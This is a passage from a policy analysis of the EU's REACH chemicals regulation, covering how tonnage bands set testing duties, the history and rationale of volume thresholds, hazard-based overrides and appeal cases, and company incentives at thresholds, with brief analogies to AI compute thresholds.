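**500 tonnes.** ECHA approves the company's testing proposals. The 90-day study reveals the fatty livers and lowers the NOAEL to 20. A longer study needs a smaller allowance for its length, so the company divides by 2 instead of 6, and the DNEL comes to 0.1. The DNEL only halves, although the NOAEL falls sixfold, because the earlier calculation already allowed for slow damage that four weeks might not reveal. The long-term study shows that corvanol stops water fleas from reproducing. The company chose rats for the prenatal study, and the fetuses are normal.

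At **5,000 tonnes**, the company now has to test rabbits, and it finds the malformations. It finds the delayed puberty in the extended one-generation study. Consumers use the coating widely, which meets the exposure condition for a cancer study. But corvanol does not meet the other condition, because it causes no mutations and the 90-day study found fat in the liver but no excess cell growth. The company therefore does not have to run the cancer study, and the tumours remain unknown.

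The company may have sold almost 1,000 tonnes a year before it had to test the substance on pregnant rabbits. It could have found the malformations one band earlier by choosing rabbits for the first prenatal study, which the law allowed. Uncertainty factors can make up for some missing data, as they did for the liver, but they are little help with effects that nobody has tested for. Until the rabbit study, the company didn't know that the label should warn of malformations.

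### What stays unknown at each band

From 1 to 10 tonnes, the standard data contain no study of repeated exposure, fertility, pregnancy or hormones. The only clue about cancer is the bacterial test, which detects many substances that damage DNA but not those that cause tumours in other ways, for example by irritating tissue for years. A company must still file any other relevant data it has, so the record for an old, well-studied substance can be much fuller. For a new substance at 5 tonnes, a record that shows no hazard is only weak evidence of safety.

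Between 10 and 100 tonnes, the 28-day and screening studies can reveal strong effects, and a positive result is worth having. A negative one is less reassuring. This is partly because the studies are short and partly because they use few animals. If a given dose harms a proportion *p* of animals, the chance that at least one animal in a group of *n* is harmed is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

The OECD's standard designs use at least 10 animals at each dose in a 28-day study, 20 in a 90-day study and 100 in a cancer study, counting both sexes. If a dose harms one animal in twenty, the chance of seeing at least one case is 40% with 10 animals, 64% with 20 and over 99% with 100. The chance of detecting the harm is lower, because some undosed animals also fall ill and a single case is weak evidence.

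Laboratories compensate for small groups of animals by using doses far above what people would normally encounter, which usually harms a larger share of the animals. A registrant that chooses low doses can therefore get a reassuring result from a study that had little chance of detecting harm. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2021/979* (2021) partly addressed this by requiring "appropriately high dose levels" in all four annexes, and a justification if the substance's properties prevent them.

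From 100 to 1,000 tonnes, a registrant should know fairly well whether a substance damages organs. The required tests can still miss effects on fertility that begin in the womb and malformations that occur only in a species the registrant didn't test. They also mostly miss cancers that arise without prior DNA damage, because the 90-day study is too short for most tumours to develop.

Above 1,000 tonnes, the largest gaps in the evidence concern cancer, harm to the developing brain and immune system, and the fertility of animals exposed since conception. For each of these, the decisive study is required only if an earlier study finds a warning sign. This saves money and animals when the earlier study is reliable, but if it misses an effect, the study that could have found it may never be done. Corvanol's tumours went unnoticed because the liver damage found in the 90-day study was not the kind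 that triggers a cancer study.

None of the four annexes lists a study specifically for hormonal disruption. The extended one-generation study is the best of the standard studies for detecting it, because it measures puberty and hormones, but it is required by default only at 1,000 tonnes. Below that level, signs of hormonal disruption may appear in studies meant for something else. A Dutch parliamentary committee made a similar complaint to the Commission, according to a document published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications service. The committee wrote that REACH's information requirements are insufficient for identifying certain hazardous properties, and that companies' filings often leave those properties unclear.

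A complete dossier can take a long time to assemble. ECHA's *Decision on a Compliance Check* for 2,2-dimethylpropane-1,3-diol, an ingredient of resins and coatings, required registrants above 100 tonnes to provide a long-term fish study by November 2024. Those above 1,000 tonnes also had to provide a prenatal study under Annex X by May 2026. Both were standard requirements, so either the registrants had not done the studies or ECHA had not accepted what they filed instead.

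### Amendments since 2021

The Commission and ECHA agreed in 2019 that parts of the annexes were too unclear, and two amendments followed. The 2021 regulation, which applied from January 2022, covered dose levels and the evidence companies may use in place of new tests. For example, it stopped companies from treating studies done since June 2008 as "existing data", a label that allows looser standards.

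*Commission Regulation (EU) 2022/477* (2022), which applied from October 2022, rewrote many of the rules on mutation, reproduction and environmental tests. It spelled out when a positive cell test must lead to an animal study, and required a full reproductive or prenatal study instead of the screening study at 10 tonnes if there is already serious concern. It also removed one of the fish tests for animal welfare reasons. The Commission described both amendments mainly as clarifications of ECHA's existing practice, but admitted that some companies would have to update their dossiers.

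In December 2025 the EU updated the test methods used under REACH. *EU Revises Testing Methods for Chemical Substances under REACH*, by the regulatory consultancy CIRS, lists six new OECD guidelines, including tests for skin allergy and eye damage that don't use live animals. The new guidelines change how laboratories test, but not which studies REACH requires at each tonnage band.

Larger changes were discussed but stalled. AgencyIQ's *REACH revision status report* describes options that would have addressed several of the blind spots, including repeated-dose and reproductive screening for low-tonnage substances and animal tests for hormonal disruption. Another option would have required the long-term water flea study from 1 tonne instead of 100, so the study would have detected corvanol's effect on reproduction from the start. Animal welfare limits how far such changes can go. REACH itself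 requires a review of the reproductive tests at 10 tonnes to promote non-animal methods, as a Commission staff paper on EU Monitor explains, and requiring mammal studies at 1 tonne would mean running them for many more substances.

On 27 April 2026 the responsible commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose a full revision of REACH. Her reason, according to CDX's *No REACH Revision for Now* (2026), was that businesses and citizens needed certainty and predictability. The Commission can still amend the annexes without reopening the main law. It could do this to require more data in the low tonnage bands, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

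## Why volume was chosen to stand in for exposure

The European directives that introduced tonnage steps, in 1979 and 1992, give no reason for them. The European Commission explained in its 2003 proposal for REACH that the more of a substance a company makes or imports, the more contact people and the environment may have with it. By then the steps were 24 years old, so the Commission was partly explaining an existing practice.

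### Tonnage steps before REACH

In 1967 the European Community adopted Directive 67/548 on classifying, packaging and labelling dangerous substances. It required companies to warn people about known dangers but did not require them to look for new ones. By the mid-1970s governments were struggling with PCBs, vinyl chloride and mercury compounds, and France had drafted its own chemicals law. The Commission asked France to wait. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1976)433* (1976) introduced a proposal that would require companies to study every new substance and notify the authorities by the day it went on sale.

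The 1976 draft had no tonnage steps. The Commission listed quantity, toxicity and exposure as separate factors for judging environmental risk. Under quantity, it wanted the forecast tonnes per year and how they would be split between uses. Under exposure, it wanted to know how widely the substance would spread, how long it would last, whether it would build up in living things and how people could dispose of it. Companies would also have to state whether the substance would stay in a closed system, go to processing industries, go to farmers and skilled trades, or reach the public. At this stage, nobody proposed using volume in place of exposure.

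The ministers who adopted the final version added the steps. Under the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 79/831/EEC* (1979), further studies could follow at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. In the recitals, where legislators give their reasons, the Council mentioned only the need for a "phased study programme". *Council Directive 92/32/EEC* (1992) added smaller steps, starting at 10 kilograms. The Council wrote that additional studies should follow when the quantity "exceeds certain limits", but again did not explain why the need for studies should depend on quantity.

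| Amount sold per year | Running total with the same effect | 1979 directive | 1992 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | None | Announcement only | Shortest dossier |
| 100 kg | 500 kg (1992 only) | Announcement only | Reduced dossier |
| 1 tonne | 5 tonnes (1992 only) | Full notification | Full notification |
| 10 tonnes | 50 tonnes | Authority may require further studies | Authority may require further studies |
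| 100 tonnes | 500 tonnes | Authority normally must require them | Authority normally must require them |
| 1,000 tonnes | 5,000 tonnes | Authority draws up a programme of long-term tests | Authority draws up a programme of long-term tests |

The thresholds from 1 tonne upwards look like those in REACH, but they worked differently. At 10 tonnes, a national official considered the substance's uses and earlier test results, then decided whether to ask for more testing. Under the 1979 list for this level, the official could request studies of fertility and malformations, and repeated-dose studies of 90 days or longer. REACH normally requires some of these studies only from 100 tonnes.

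The REACH bands have no equivalent of the running totals. A company that sold 8 tonnes a year never reached the yearly step at 10 but passed a total of 50 tonnes in its seventh year. The 1992 directive also partly addressed the problem of the five solvent importers. If several companies notified a substance from the same foreign manufacturer, the authorities added up their tonnes and held them collectively responsible for the extra tests. If the five had shared a supplier, they would together have had to meet the requirements for 450 tonnes.

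These steps applied only to new substances, those that reached the market after September 1981. The 100,106 substances already on sale were exempt, and they made up more than 99% of the total volume. A company therefore had to test 20 kilograms of a new dye while another could sell 20,000 tonnes of an old solvent without testing it, which made little sense if exposure was the reason for the steps.

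In 1993 the Council adopted Regulation 793/93 on the old substances. Companies reported data they already had, with the heaviest duties above 1,000 tonnes a year, and national authorities assessed the risks of substances on a priority list. The European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001), the White Paper that first proposed REACH, reports that the list had grown to about 140 substances and that only a few assessments were finished. It adds that the authorities could demand new tests only after showing that a substance might present a serious risk, which was almost impossible without the tests.

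The White Paper also records a complaint that the steps for new substances took too little account of differences in exposure. The European Commission accepted that authorities should be able to waive or extend tests for a substance depending on how people would be exposed to it. It also wanted them to be able to require more testing when the combined volume of all producers went well beyond the next threshold. But it kept each company's own tonnage as the starting point, raised the lowest threshold from 10 kilograms to 1 tonne, and proposed to apply the same steps to old and new substances.

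### The reason given in 2003

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2003)644-1* (2003) explains that the information requirements vary with tonnage "since this gives an indication of the potential for exposure". The Commission claimed only that tonnage indicates how much exposure there could be, not how much there is.

The European Commission used the same reasoning elsewhere in the proposal. Substances below a tonne would need no registration because they had less potential for exposure and because the system had to stay workable. Companies with the largest volumes would register first. Those that moved more than 1,000 tonnes of an intermediate between sites would have to file more data than those that moved less. The Commission also wanted the tonnage steps to keep the cost of each study in proportion to its likely benefit.

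The REACH proposal required companies to count the tonnes they made or imported, rather than the tonnes they placed on the market, as under the older directives. The Commission expected this to help protect workers, who handle a substance whether or not their employer sells it in Europe. A text of the law from the Council of the European Union (2006) likewise applies the rules to substances made for export, partly to protect workers' health. This fits the exposure argument, because a worker who fills drums for export breathes the same vapour as one who fills them for local customers.

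Not everyone accepted volume as the main criterion. According to the European Parliament's *Human health, environment, sustainable development*, a parliamentary committee wanted companies to register substances below a tonne as well. Under the UK Presidency's *REACH*, a compromise text from 2005, a company's duties between 1 and 10 tonnes would depend on the substance's properties, uses and likely exposure as well as its volume. The Parliament and Council kept the Commission's reason for the tonnage steps almost unchanged in the final law.

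### The argument for volume

Assembled from these documents, the argument has four premises:

1. A substance that companies make or import in larger amounts tends to reach more people and places.
2. A company knows its volume before it has tested anything.
3. An inspector can check the figure.
4. Exposure itself is expensive to measure.

If all four are true, a regulator who still knows almost nothing about the substance has a good reason to start with volume when deciding how much testing to require.

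A company can usually estimate next year's tonnage from its production plans and raw material orders, but it needs laboratory tests to estimate toxicity. An importer who knows only that an adhesive contains between 10% and 30% solvent can't calculate the exact tonnage of solvent, but can work out an upper limit.

The third is true in principle, since inspectors can ask a company to document its volumes. In practice, the registered figures may be old. The European Commission's *Public consultation on the targeted revision of the REACH Regulation* (2022) asked experts whether outdated tonnage data was hindering registration. Still, it is easier to find out how much solvent a factory bought than how many of its customers' employees wear gloves when handling it.

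Experience under Regulation 793/93 supports the fourth premise. National authorities had legal powers, a short list of substances and years to work, yet in many cases they could not identify all the relevant uses of a substance. Measuring what gets into people's bodies is harder still. *Biomonitoring-Based Risk Assessment of Pyrethroid Exposure in the U.S. Population* describes how researchers calculate daily intake of common insecticides from the estimated typical concentration of their breakdown products in people's urine. The method has to allow for samples with too little to detect, and it assumes that people take in the chemical as fast as they get rid of it.

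A new substance presents a simpler obstacle. Nobody has come into contact with it yet, so there is nothing to measure in anyone's urine. A regulator who waited for exposure data would have to let people be exposed first. Volume can be forecast before then, which is probably its biggest advantage.

### What measured exposure shows

The first premise is an empirical claim, and the most doubtful of the four. Suppose that companies put *V* tonnes of a substance on the market in a year and that a fraction *f* of it ends up in people's bodies. The total amount that people take in is

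$$E = V \times f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log E = \log V + \log f$$

If volume and the fraction vary independently of each other, then the share of the variation in exposure (on the logarithmic scale) that volume explains is

$$R^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\log V)}{\operatorname{Var}(\log V) + \operatorname{Var}(\log f)}$$

Volume is a good guide to exposure only if it varies more than the fraction of a chemical that reaches people. Volumes range from 1 tonne to more than a million, but the fraction also varies widely, from almost nothing for a chemical in sealed equipment to nearly everything for one that people swallow.

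The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has compared such factors with measurements in a project called ExpoCast. The measurements come from NHANES, a national survey that collects urine and blood from a sample of Americans. In 2013 Wambaugh and colleagues inferred people's intake of 82 chemicals that had usable urine data. They compared these intakes with predictions from two models of how chemicals travel through air, water and soil to people, and with a simple indicator of whether people used the chemical indoors or in consumer products. The indicator of use predicted exposure best.

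A year later Wambaugh and colleagues tried a wider set of predictors on 106 chemicals. They used linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of factors that best matches the measured intakes. Five factors together explained about half of the variation in intake between chemicals. Four described how a chemical was used, such as whether it was a pesticide ingredient or had industrial but no consumer uses, and the fifth was production volume.

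This gives the first premise some support, because volume helped to predict exposure even after the researchers accounted for use. But the figure of half covers all five factors together, so volume alone explains less. Even a regulator who knew all five would often badly misjudge exposure to a particular chemical.

Later American work estimates exposure largely from how chemicals are used. *Computational Exposure Science* describes EPA research on consumer products that treats exposure as dependent on the type of product containing a chemical and how people use that product. To learn what the products contained, the EPA had to build a database, partly by scanning documents and extracting the ingredients automatically. *The CompTox Chemistry Dashboard*, a paper on the EPA's public chemicals database, lists product category, concentration in the product and the chemical's function as important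 indicators of likely exposure.

The evidence has limits. Scientists tend to test urine for chemicals they already expect to find, so a regression on those chemicals omits most of the ones that reach hardly anyone. Including them could make volume look like a better or worse predictor of exposure. The evidence also covers few chemicals. For example, a test of the newer screening tool described in *Exposure Prioritization (Ex Priori)* could compare predictions with inferred human intakes for only 42. Urine data also don't measure exposure in fish.

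The American results make volume look like a better guide to exposure than a test of REACH would, because the EPA's production figures are national totals, whereas a REACH band depends on one company's tonnage. The number of suppliers varies between substances, so one company's tonnage must be a worse guide to exposure than the national total.

A European test would need good measurements of the chemicals in people's bodies and good data from companies. The EU funded a large biomonitoring programme, HBM4EU, from 2017 to 2022, so the measurements exist for some chemicals. The company data are weaker. In its 2022 consultation, the European Commission acknowledged shortcomings in the use and exposure data that companies file, and asked experts whether gaps in how companies divide their tonnage between uses were part of the problem.

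In 2001 the European Commission saw a difficulty with basing test requirements on use, even if use predicts exposure better than volume does. If the tests depended on declared uses, a manufacturer would have a reason to declare as few as possible to avoid testing, then wait for a customer with a different use to pay for the tests. The manufacturer could then add that use to its own list and sell more. Uses also change after registration, often without the manufacturer hearing about it. Tonnage is a cruder measure, but a company can lower its reported tonnage only by selling less, dividing the business between legal entities or lying.

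### Where volume misleads

Suppose a company makes 5,000 tonnes a year of an intermediate that stays in sealed tanks and pipes until it is converted into another substance. Through leaks and maintenance, workers absorb one part in a hundred million, or 50 grams a year in total. Another company imports 2 tonnes a year of an ingredient for hand cream, and a tenth of it, or 200 kilograms, passes through people's skin. The hand-cream ingredient has one 2,500th of the volume but leads to 4,000 times the intake.

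Companies will probably correct overestimates of exposure, which cost them money, but not underestimates. REACH lets the company with the intermediate file less data if it can show strict control, so it has a reason to tell ECHA that its tonnage overstates exposure. The hand-cream importer has no such reason to report that 2 tonnes understates exposure. At that volume, the standard requirements include no repeated-dose study, although people may rub the cream into their hands every day for decades.

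Persistent substances cause a different problem, because REACH counts the tonnes of a single year and the environment keeps the tonnes of earlier ones. If *q* tonnes escape every year and half of what is present breaks down every *h* years, the amount present after *t* years is

$$M(t) = \frac{q\,h}{\ln 2}\left(1 - 2^{-t/h}\right)$$

If 5 tonnes of a substance enter the environment each year and its half-life is a week, the amount present levels off at about 140 kilograms. If the half-life is 20 years, the amount reaches 93 tonnes after three decades and is still rising towards 144. Both substances stay in the lowest tonnage band. The White Paper mentions a real case of build-up, the flame retardant pentabromodiphenyl ether, which scientists were finding in increasing amounts in breast milk.

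The running totals in the older directives would have brought both substances to an official's attention. The second, at 5 tonnes a year, would have reached 50 tonnes after ten years. They would have counted the first too, even though it had long since broken down, so they were a crude way to deal with persistence. But the official could then have asked for more studies of the one that lasted. The European Commission recognised in 2003 that once a persistent substance has accumulated, regulators can't reverse the build-up. It used this point to justify requiring permission for the worst such substances, but did not build it into the tonnage bands.

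### Sorting and judging

Defenders of volume can accept all these cases and reply that regulators use volume only to sort substances, not to judge them. The White Paper estimated that companies sold about 30,000 existing substances above a tonne a year, and that about 5,000 of them exceeded 100 tonnes. Authorities could not study 30,000 substances closely at once, and a rough way to pick 5,000 was better than none. The Centre for the Governance of AI paper defends training compute in much the same way.

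The reply works well for the registration deadlines. REACH phased in the older substances, generally starting with those produced or imported in the largest volumes. If volume gave the hand-cream ingredient too late a deadline, its importer still had to register it, but some years later than it should have.

Volume works less well as a first filter for the tonnage bands, which set how much a company must find out for as long as its volume stays the same. A good first filter is followed by a closer review that can catch its mistakes. In the lowest band that review may never happen, because the data are too sparse to give anyone reason to think the substance belongs in another band.

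The 1979 directive came closer to judging substances individually, because an official looked at each one that reached 10 tonnes and decided what evidence to require. These decisions took staff, and by 2001 the older system was consuming much of the authorities' resources while covering only some 2,700 new substances. Standard lists of studies let REACH cover far more, but they require the same studies for substances that people encounter in very different ways.

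Test results for new substances suggest that low volume is little evidence of safety. These substances made up less than 1% of the total volume on the market in 2001, and systematic testing had found about 70% of them to be dangerous. The legal definition of "dangerous" was broad and included irritants and flammable liquids, so the figure does not mean that 70% were serious poisons.

The parliamentary committee that wanted to include substances below a tonne suggested sorting them by signs of danger. Under its plan, most would have gone through a simplified registration by 2012, but any that raised concern in an earlier screening would have needed full registration. This would have caught some hazardous substances that a volume threshold misses, if the screening could recognise them. The legislators kept the one-tonne floor.

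## Hazard and use triggers that override tonnage

A company's tonnage band is only the starting point for what it owes. A substance's properties and uses can add studies to the list or take them off. If *W* stands for the studies that a finding or low exposure excuses, and *A* for whatever a finding or a use adds, the earlier formula for the duty becomes

$$\text{Duty}(x) = \left(\bigcup_{i:\, t_i \le x} D_i \setminus W\right) \cup A$$

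Both *W* and *A* depend on what somebody already knows about the substance, which is usually least in the low bands.

### Old substances at 1 to 10 tonnes

For some older "phase-in" substances at 1 to 10 tonnes, the registrant can submit just the physical and chemical data. Under REACHOnline's *Annex VII*, it owes the full Annex VII set if the substance meets the criteria in Annex III, which can happen in two ways:

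- Computer models or other evidence suggest that it probably causes cancer, inheritable mutations or reproductive harm, or that it persists in the environment and builds up in living things.
- People use it in ways that spread it widely, particularly in consumer products, and the evidence suggests that it belongs in any health or environmental hazard class.

An old substance that irritates skin therefore needs the full set if it goes into household cleaners, but probably not if it stays inside a few factories.

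The rule came out of negotiations between the member states. The European Commission's 2003 proposal would have required the basic set for every substance from 1 tonne. In 2005 the UK Presidency suggested requiring it only for substances that met simple criteria of concern, and accepting the information companies already had on the rest. Because fewer substances would need the set, the Presidency added acute toxicity, biodegradation and harm to algae to it. It also proposed that ECHA direct some compliance checks at low-volume dossiers that omitted the set. Like the Presidency's proposal, the final law required more data on fewer substances, but it limited the exemption to phase-in substances and required physical and chemical data even for those exempted.

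Annex III's weakness is that a company owes the tests that would reveal a hazard only if it already has reason to suspect one. If corvanol were an old substance, its use in consumer wood coatings would meet half of the second criterion. But unless a model or an old study indicated some hazard, the company could register 5 tonnes a year without finding out that corvanol irritates eyes.

The trigger is not entirely circular, because a computer model built on data from other chemicals can flag a substance that nobody has tested. How much this helps depends on how common hazards are. Suppose that 70% of 1,000 old substances in consumer products are hazardous, the share the 2001 White Paper reported for new substances. Suppose also that the models recognise 80% of the hazardous substances and wrongly flag 10% of the others. They will miss 140 hazardous substances and correctly clear 270 harmless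 ones, so about a third of the substances that go untested will be hazardous. If only 10% of the original 1,000 were hazardous, that share would be about 2%. The error rates are invented, but the comparison suggests that Annex III is a poor filter for common hazards such as irritation, even with fairly good models.

The registrant makes the prediction itself. ECHA has published an inventory of substances for which it found signs of concern, but a substance that isn't in the inventory may still meet the criteria. One reform option is to require more data from every registrant at 1 to 10 tonnes, which would make the prediction matter less.

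### Results that lead to further studies

Above the lowest band, most overrides are in the second column of Annexes VII to X. Some bring a study forward from a higher band. The ECHA Board of Appeal's *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2023) concerned a company, Cytec Engineered Materials, from which ECHA had demanded a long-term fish study and tests of how the substance breaks down in water, soil and sediment. These are normally Annex IX studies, but ECHA relied on the second column of Annex VIII. (The Board of Appeal is an independent panel within ECHA that hears companies' objections to its decisions.)

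Other rules depend on the outcome of an earlier test. In one case before the ECHA Board of Appeal, ECHA had used the second column of Annex IX to request a mutation study in live rodents. The laboratory could choose between two methods, but if it used genetically modified animals, it also had to collect sperm-producing or egg-producing cells and store them for up to five years. If a question about inheritable damage came up later, it could examine the stored cells without dosing more animals.

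Besides the second column, the rules for the chemical safety assessment and the criteria for persistent and bioaccumulative substances can together lead to requests for further testing. ECHA used them to request a fish bioaccumulation study in another case that reached its Board of Appeal.

A dispute over an organic peroxide shows how strong a finding has to be to trigger a further study. In *Nouryon Functional Chemicals BV and Others v European Chemicals Agency* (General Court, 2025), four companies challenged a request for the extended one-generation study. They had registered the peroxide between 2011 and 2013 at 100 to 1,000 tonnes, a band in which that study is compulsory only if earlier results raise concern. In a 28-day study with five males in each group, some rats at every dose had damaged testes. In a 90-day study, males on the highest dose had fewer sperm. The companies considered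 these results incidental and offered to do the smaller screening study first.

The General Court, which hears challenges to decisions of EU agencies, sided with ECHA on this request. ECHA has discretion in judging whether results raise a concern, but once it finds one, and no exemption applies, it must require the study. It doesn't have to show that the study is necessary or better than the alternatives, because the legislators already decided that. It also doesn't have to prove that the substance harms fertility. Annex IX requires the study after "adverse effects" or "other concerns", and the judges interpreted "other concerns" as not requiring proof of harm.

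ECHA had also asked for extra groups of offspring in which to look for damage to the developing brain. The second column allows this if there are "particular concerns", for example because of the way the substance acts in the body. ECHA argued that enlarged cells in the rats' thyroids might mean disturbed hormone levels in pregnant animals, which could affect the brains of their young. The Board of Appeal agreed, but wrote that only one of the 20 undosed rats had the same thyroid change, when eight did. The General Court annulled this part of the request because the Board might have decided differently if it had known the correct number.

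So the law lets ECHA act on a fairly modest suspicion, but ECHA has to get the facts behind that suspicion right. The process is also slow. The companies have until 26 December 2026 to submit the basic study, about thirteen years after the last of them registered, and the peroxide has been on the market throughout.

### Results that excuse studies

The second column also lets registrants leave studies out, sometimes because a substance is already known to be very hazardous. If a company knows that its substance causes cancer by damaging DNA, and suitable protective measures are in place, it can skip the reproductive studies, since their results would hardly change how people should handle the substance. Laboratories should also avoid giving animals a corrosive substance at concentrations that burn them.

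Annex XI adds general exemptions that apply across the bands, including one for low exposure. From 10 tonnes, a company can omit the repeated-dose and reproductive studies if it shows that exposure is absent or insignificant throughout the substance's life cycle. From 100 tonnes, it can also omit the Annex IX and X studies on the same grounds. According to REACHOnline, it can't use this exemption to avoid the Annex VII studies. This makes sense because these cheaper tests give the first indication of the substance's hazards, and exposure can change later.

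For each omitted study, the registrant must name the rule it relies on and give its reasons in the dossier. The omission then stands unless ECHA examines the dossier in a compliance check and disagrees.

### The LANXESS decision

On 7 May 2026 the Board of Appeal decided case A-008-2024, which concerned how broadly ECHA can apply an override. ECHA had checked the registration of tris(methylphenyl) phosphate and ordered a developmental neurotoxicity study, in which a laboratory doses pregnant and nursing rats and then examines the behaviour and brains of their young. The chemical company LANXESS Deutschland appealed.

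There was reason to study the substance's effects on the nervous system. One form of it paralysed thousands of Americans in 1930, after a manufacturer used it to adulterate a ginger extract that people drank for its alcohol. Modern products contain very little of that form. The appeal, however, was decided on whether the provision ECHA cited allowed it to request this study.

According to Freyr Solutions, a regulatory consultancy, the Board found that the Annex VIII provision ECHA cited did not clearly authorise a test of the developing brain. ECHA may request additional information under Annex VIII during a compliance check, but that provision deals with effects seen in repeated-dose studies. REACH covers tests of the developing brain in the reproductive toxicity rules of Annexes IX and X, and authorities can also investigate such effects through substance evaluation. The Board annulled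 the decision and sent the case back to ECHA.

In the peroxide case, ECHA relied on a rule in Annex IX that expressly covers developmental neurotoxicity, gives examples of findings that justify testing for it, and allows ECHA to require the test. ECHA lost that part of the case only because of a miscount. Against LANXESS, by contrast, it relied on a more general power to follow up worrying results, and lost on the law. An override meant to support a large and expensive study probably has to specify the type of harm, the kind of finding that is sufficient, and the regulator's power to demand the evidence. If it only gives the regulator a general permission to ask for more, a company can argue that the legislators dealt with the subject elsewhere.

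The drawback of such precision is that legislators can only write specific rules for harms they have thought of. The issue also affects more than one substance. In its newsletter, Austria's economic chamber, WKÖ (2026), lists a further Board of Appeal decision on the same type of study, covering four cases from 2025.

### Substance evaluation

REACH has a more open-ended power for harms that the annexes don't cover. In a substance evaluation, a national authority examines a substance that may pose a risk, and ECHA can then require studies that no tonnage band includes. Substance evaluation is the closest thing in REACH to the designation of an AI model below the compute threshold.

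ECHA's *Registrant's guide* (2022) describes how authorities choose substances for evaluation. ECHA and the member states keep a three-year list, which they normally update each March, and select candidates by hazard, exposure and tonnage. They can add up the tonnes of all registrants, so the five solvent importers would together count as 450 tonnes. Substance evaluation can therefore make up for one of the main defects of counting by company, but only for substances that the authorities select.

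Many substances that meet the criteria never get onto the list, because the authorities also consider whether more information would settle the concern and whether the member states have the capacity to do the work. Listing a substance has no immediate legal effect on its registrants. Once the evaluation begins, the national authority has twelve months to draft a request for information if it needs one.

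In one unusual request, ECHA asked for a study of tadpoles exposed to DPHP, a substance that makes plastics flexible, using a design that departed from the standard one. Tadpoles need thyroid hormones to turn into frogs, so a chemical that disturbs those hormones can delay or distort the change. The registrants appealed, and the ECHA Board of Appeal's *Summary of the Decision of 23 April 2024* (2024) lists proportionality, necessity and the burden of proof among the issues.

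ECHA didn't have to justify the need for the peroxide study, because legislators had written the requirement into Annex IX. In substance evaluation, it must justify each study it requests. Under the Board's earlier decisions, ECHA must show that the available evidence indicates a potential risk, that the risk needs to be clarified, and that the results could realistically lead to better protection. Companies often argue that it has not done so. Fieldfisher, a law firm, describes a challenge over ziram, a chemical used to make rubber. ECHA wanted a study of ziram's effects on the adult and developing nervous system because of a suspected link to Parkinson-like disorders. The companies objected on five grounds, including that ECHA had not met the legal standard. Lexgo's *ECHA Board of Appeal annuls ECHA's decision on substance evaluation* (2018) describes another case, in which the Board struck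 down a decision requesting a reproductive study and a soil test, eighteen months after ECHA had issued it.

### Duties with no minimum tonnage

A firm that makes only 900 kilograms of a toxic substance a year must still classify its hazards and label the product before selling it, because the EU's separate regulation on classification and labelling has no minimum tonnage. The regulation recently added new hazard classes, including one for hormone disruption, and companies must take them into account for every mixture they place on the market after 1 May 2026, according to MSDS-Europe's *Newsletter 2026/01* (2026).

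However, classification mostly relies on existing data. A company may have to test whether its product burns or explodes, but it generally doesn't have to commission new toxicity studies. If nobody has studied the substance's toxicity, the firm can lawfully sell the 900 kilograms without a health warning.

Authorisation, which requires companies to get permission to use a substance, also depends on the substance's properties instead of its volume. Authorities first identify a "substance of very high concern", such as one that causes cancer or stays in the environment almost indefinitely, and put it on a public candidate list. ECHA then recommends some of these substances for authorisation, and the Commission decides which ones will require it. After a set date, companies need permission to use those substances, whether they use 50 kilograms or 5,000 tonnes. The substances covered in EcoMundo's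 *ECHA opens public consultation on its 13th draft recommendation* include UV-329, which protects plastics from sunlight and is both very persistent and very bioaccumulative, and triphenyl phosphate, a flame retardant that disrupts hormones in wildlife. Tonnage still affects which substances ECHA recommends first, because the agency normally gives priority to those with high volumes, widespread uses or persistent and bioaccumulative properties.

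Authorisation strongly overrides tonnage for the substances it covers, since the company must apply and supply the evidence. But a few substances account for most of its use. In *Update EU-Chemikalienrecht 2025 mit REACH Schwerpunkt* (2025), Austria's environment ministry (BMLUK) counted more than 90 authorisation decisions that an EU committee had discussed and voted on since May 2024. About 86% concerned chromium(VI) compounds, which companies use to make aircraft, cars and military equipment.

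These duties have no tonnage floor, but they depend on evidence that is mostly required only above certain tonnages. The malformations Corvanol caused in rabbits might make it a substance of very high concern, but before the rabbit study the authorities would have had no reason to put it on the candidate list.

### Who has to act

The table sorts the overrides by their effect and by who has to make the first move.

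| Override | What sets it off | Effect | Who acts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III | A predicted serious hazard, or widespread use and any predicted hazard | Restores the full Annex VII set for an old substance | Registrant |
| Second column, adding | A worrying result or property | Raises duties | Registrant, or ECHA if the registrant doesn't act |
| Second column, excusing | A result or property that makes a study unnecessary | Lowers duties | Registrant |
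| Low exposure (Annex XI) | Evidence that exposure is absent or insignificant | Lowers duties from 10 tonnes | Registrant |
| Substance evaluation | Suspected risk | Raises duties, with no fixed list of studies | National authority |
| Classification and labelling | Evidence of a hazard | Adds a label at any tonnage | Supplier |
| Authorisation | Properties of very high concern | Adds a need for permission at any tonnage | Authorities, then the company |

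Overrides that lower duties take effect without a regulator having to invoke them, as soon as the registrant files a dossier that passes the completeness check. Some overrides that raise duties are also meant to start with the registrant, who should propose the next study after a worrying result. But the registrant has an incentive to treat the result as incidental, as the peroxide companies did, and the override then has no effect until ECHA examines the dossier.

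The overrides therefore have the same imbalance between the sealed intermediate and the hand-cream ingredient, and ECHA and the national authorities have limited staff to correct it. Legislators can reduce it by making the larger duty the default and requiring the company to justify an exemption. REACH already does this for new substances at 1 to 10 tonnes, for which registrants must submit the full Annex VII set whether or not anyone suspects a hazard.

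## How companies respond to the tonnage thresholds

A solvent importer that goes from 99 tonnes a year to 100 owes the Annex IX studies, and the profit on one extra tonne will not pay for a 90-day rat study. A company in this position can do four quite different things:

- It can declare less than it makes or imports, which is illegal.
- It can actually make or import less, which is legal.
- It can grow past the threshold and update its registration late or never, which breaks Article 22 of REACH.
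- It can register in the higher band with some of the studies missing, then make a tonnage downgrade when ECHA asks for them. Whether this is legitimate depends on the reason for the downgrade, and companies have fought ECHA over it since 2020.

To an outsider all four can look the same: a registration at 10 to 100 tonnes with no Annex IX studies in it.

### When staying below a threshold pays

Suppose that a company could sell *q* tonnes a year, which is above a threshold *t*. It earns a profit of *m* on each tonne before paying for any studies. The next annex costs it *K* a year, meaning the price of the studies divided by the number of years it expects to go on selling. Stopping just below the threshold pays when the studies cost more than the profit on the tonnes forgone:

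$$K > m\,(q - t)$$

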